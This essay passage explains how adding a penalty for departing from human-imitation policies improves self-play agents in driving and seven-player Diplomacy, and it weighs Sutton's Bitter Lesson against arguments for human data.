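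One solution is to write a more detailed reward. GIGAFLOW, a 2025 self-play system for driving, needed nine individually tuned reward terms to produce natural driving. Cornelisse and colleagues instead kept the simple reward and added a penalty, of the kind used in kickstarting, for moving away from a policy trained to copy human driving. Unlike a kickstarted agent, theirs starts from random behaviour, so the human driving affects it only through the penalty, which lasts throughout training. In effect, the penalty turns a policy specification into part of the reward specification, because the agent is penalised for driving unlike a person.

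The simple reward is still necessary. Agents with a penalty based on only 10 minutes of human driving scored lower than agents with no human data. Those with 30 minutes or more did at least as well as agents with no human data, and drove much better than the copied policies they were anchored to. A leading method that relies on copying alone, trained on 52 days of driving, produced the most realistic movements but caused collisions in 1.6 per cent of trips, compared with 0.7 per cent for the agents with 30 minutes of human data.

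### What equal scores can hide

The same experiment produced an almost exact tie. Each agent drove among cars that replayed recorded human trips. It scored 1 for a trip if it reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | Self-play only | Self-play with 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.967 | 0.968 |
| Trips with a collision that the agent caused | 2.1% | 0.7% |
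| Trips in which the agent left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |

The scores are equal because the agent with human data caused fewer collisions but left the road more often, and the score counts both failures the same. The collisions also differed in severity, which matters to other road users. About 23 per cent of those caused by the self-play agent involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2 per cent for an agent with human data.

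The recorded cars can't react to the agent, so this is only a rough test of driving among people. In the 200 hardest situations, the agents with human data caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8 per cent of trips.

Equal scores can be even less informative when an agent has been tested only with copies of itself. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, and both score 1 if they keep to the same side, left or right, and 0 if they don't. Self-play will settle on left in about half of training runs and right in the other half. Every agent will then score 1 with its own copies, but those that keep right will score 0 in Britain. More self-play can't correct this because the agents already get the maximum reward, but one short recording of British traffic would be enough to show which side to use.

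DORA seems to have had this problem in seven-player Diplomacy. A single DORA scored 11.0 per cent among six SearchBots, and a single SearchBot scored only 1.1 per cent among six DORAs, so each was at a disadvantage among copies of the other. Even separate training runs of DORA apparently learned different ways of cooperating, since an agent from one run scored only 7.5 per cent against six copies of an agent from another, and 3.2 per cent with the roles reversed.

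A human start did not reliably prevent this. The best human-started agent in the 2021 study scored 36.3 per cent against SearchBots after 50,000 updates, but only 28.4 per cent after 300,000. There was a similar pattern in earlier work by Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), who trained an agent on human games and then by self-play in *No Press Diplomacy*. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that, after self-play, this agent was stronger among self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitated people.

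Their own agent, Diplodocus, keeps human play as a lasting influence. When it plans a move, it maximises

u(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ),

where u(π) is the expected result of policy π, τ is a policy that copies human players, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ sets the strength of the penalty. After enough rounds of planning, the probability of each action a is proportional to

τ(a) exp( Q(a)/λ ),

where Q(a) is the action's estimated value. Suppose people choose a cautious move 80 per cent of the time and a bold one 20 per cent, but the bold move is worth 0.1 more. With λ at 1, the agent plays the bold move 22 per cent of the time. With λ at 0.1 the figure is 40 per cent, and with λ at 0.01 it is over 99 per cent. Diplodocus uses a range of values to predict the other players, who differ in how closely they follow common practice, and a low value to choose its own moves. It can therefore play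 better than people while still expecting them to behave like people.

The 2022 study compared these agents in games with a mixed group of other programs.

| Agent | Use of human play in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | none | 13% ± 1% |
| DNVI | starting policy and value estimates | 15% ± 1% |
| Diplodocus-High | lasting penalty | 28% ± 1% |

DORA's and DNVI's scores are close enough that a standard test would not find a significant difference. Diplodocus scored about twice as high by using human data differently, so the near-tie reflects how DNVI used the data more than how useful human data can be in Diplomacy.

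The researchers then entered their agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, with one agent and six people in each game. Diplodocus-High averaged 27 per cent and ranked first of the 43 participants who played at least five games, while DORA averaged 13 per cent and ranked 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. But three expert players, who judged the games without knowing which agent was which, all chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

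Researchers have since applied the idea to driving. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) added a similar penalty to PPO, but a slow simulator limited training to 140 million steps. *SPACeR* (2025) used a large model of human driving to reward human-like behaviour during self-play. The 2026 study trained for 20 billion steps, and its main contribution was measuring how little human data the method needs.

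### Is human knowledge only a shortcut?

Some prominent reinforcement learning researchers expect human initialisation to matter less over time. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly overtaken methods that rely on human knowledge, mainly because computation keeps getting cheaper. He accepts that if available computation were constant, human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance.

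The crossed experiment gives both agents the same amount of practice, so its result may not hold when both have more. A human-started agent might win at every amount of practice researchers can run today and tie at an amount they can run in five years. Repeating the experiment with ten and a hundred times as much practice would directly test Sutton's claim. If the gap closes, the human start had saved exploration that more computation could also provide.

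Silver and Sutton (2025) predicted in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents will become superhuman by learning "predominantly from experience", which leaves some room for a human start. Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, appears to rule that out. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investors Huang and Lin, describes the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, and in September *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026) reported that it had brought in six senior people. Three of them had worked on AlphaStar, which relied on human games throughout its training. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* says that Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. For now, these are bets on what will work, and they add no evidence about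 whether agents without human data can catch up.

Other researchers disagree. In his reply to Sutton, *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) argued that a method has to be judged by its total cost, and that supposedly general methods still depend on human ingenuity, for example in designing the network. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind, still think language models can go a long way.

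The case for human-initialised policies rests on cost, legibility and compatibility with people. Sutton's argument is most persuasive on cost when a fast simulator exists. Cornelisse and colleagues generated about 63 years of driving experience in 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. Robots that practise in real time can't gather experience this quickly.

The argument has less force on legibility, because more computation may raise an agent's score without making its decisions any easier to follow.

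Compatibility with people is the hardest problem for agents that learn only by self-play. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that even infinite computation would not guarantee good cooperation with people, because there are many ways to cooperate and people use only some of them. A supporter of learning from experience could reply that an agent can learn human conventions by practising with people instead of with its own copies. On the narrow road, the agent could learn which side to use from a single meeting with a British driver. But it would then be learning from human behaviour, and its first mistake could cause a head-on collision.
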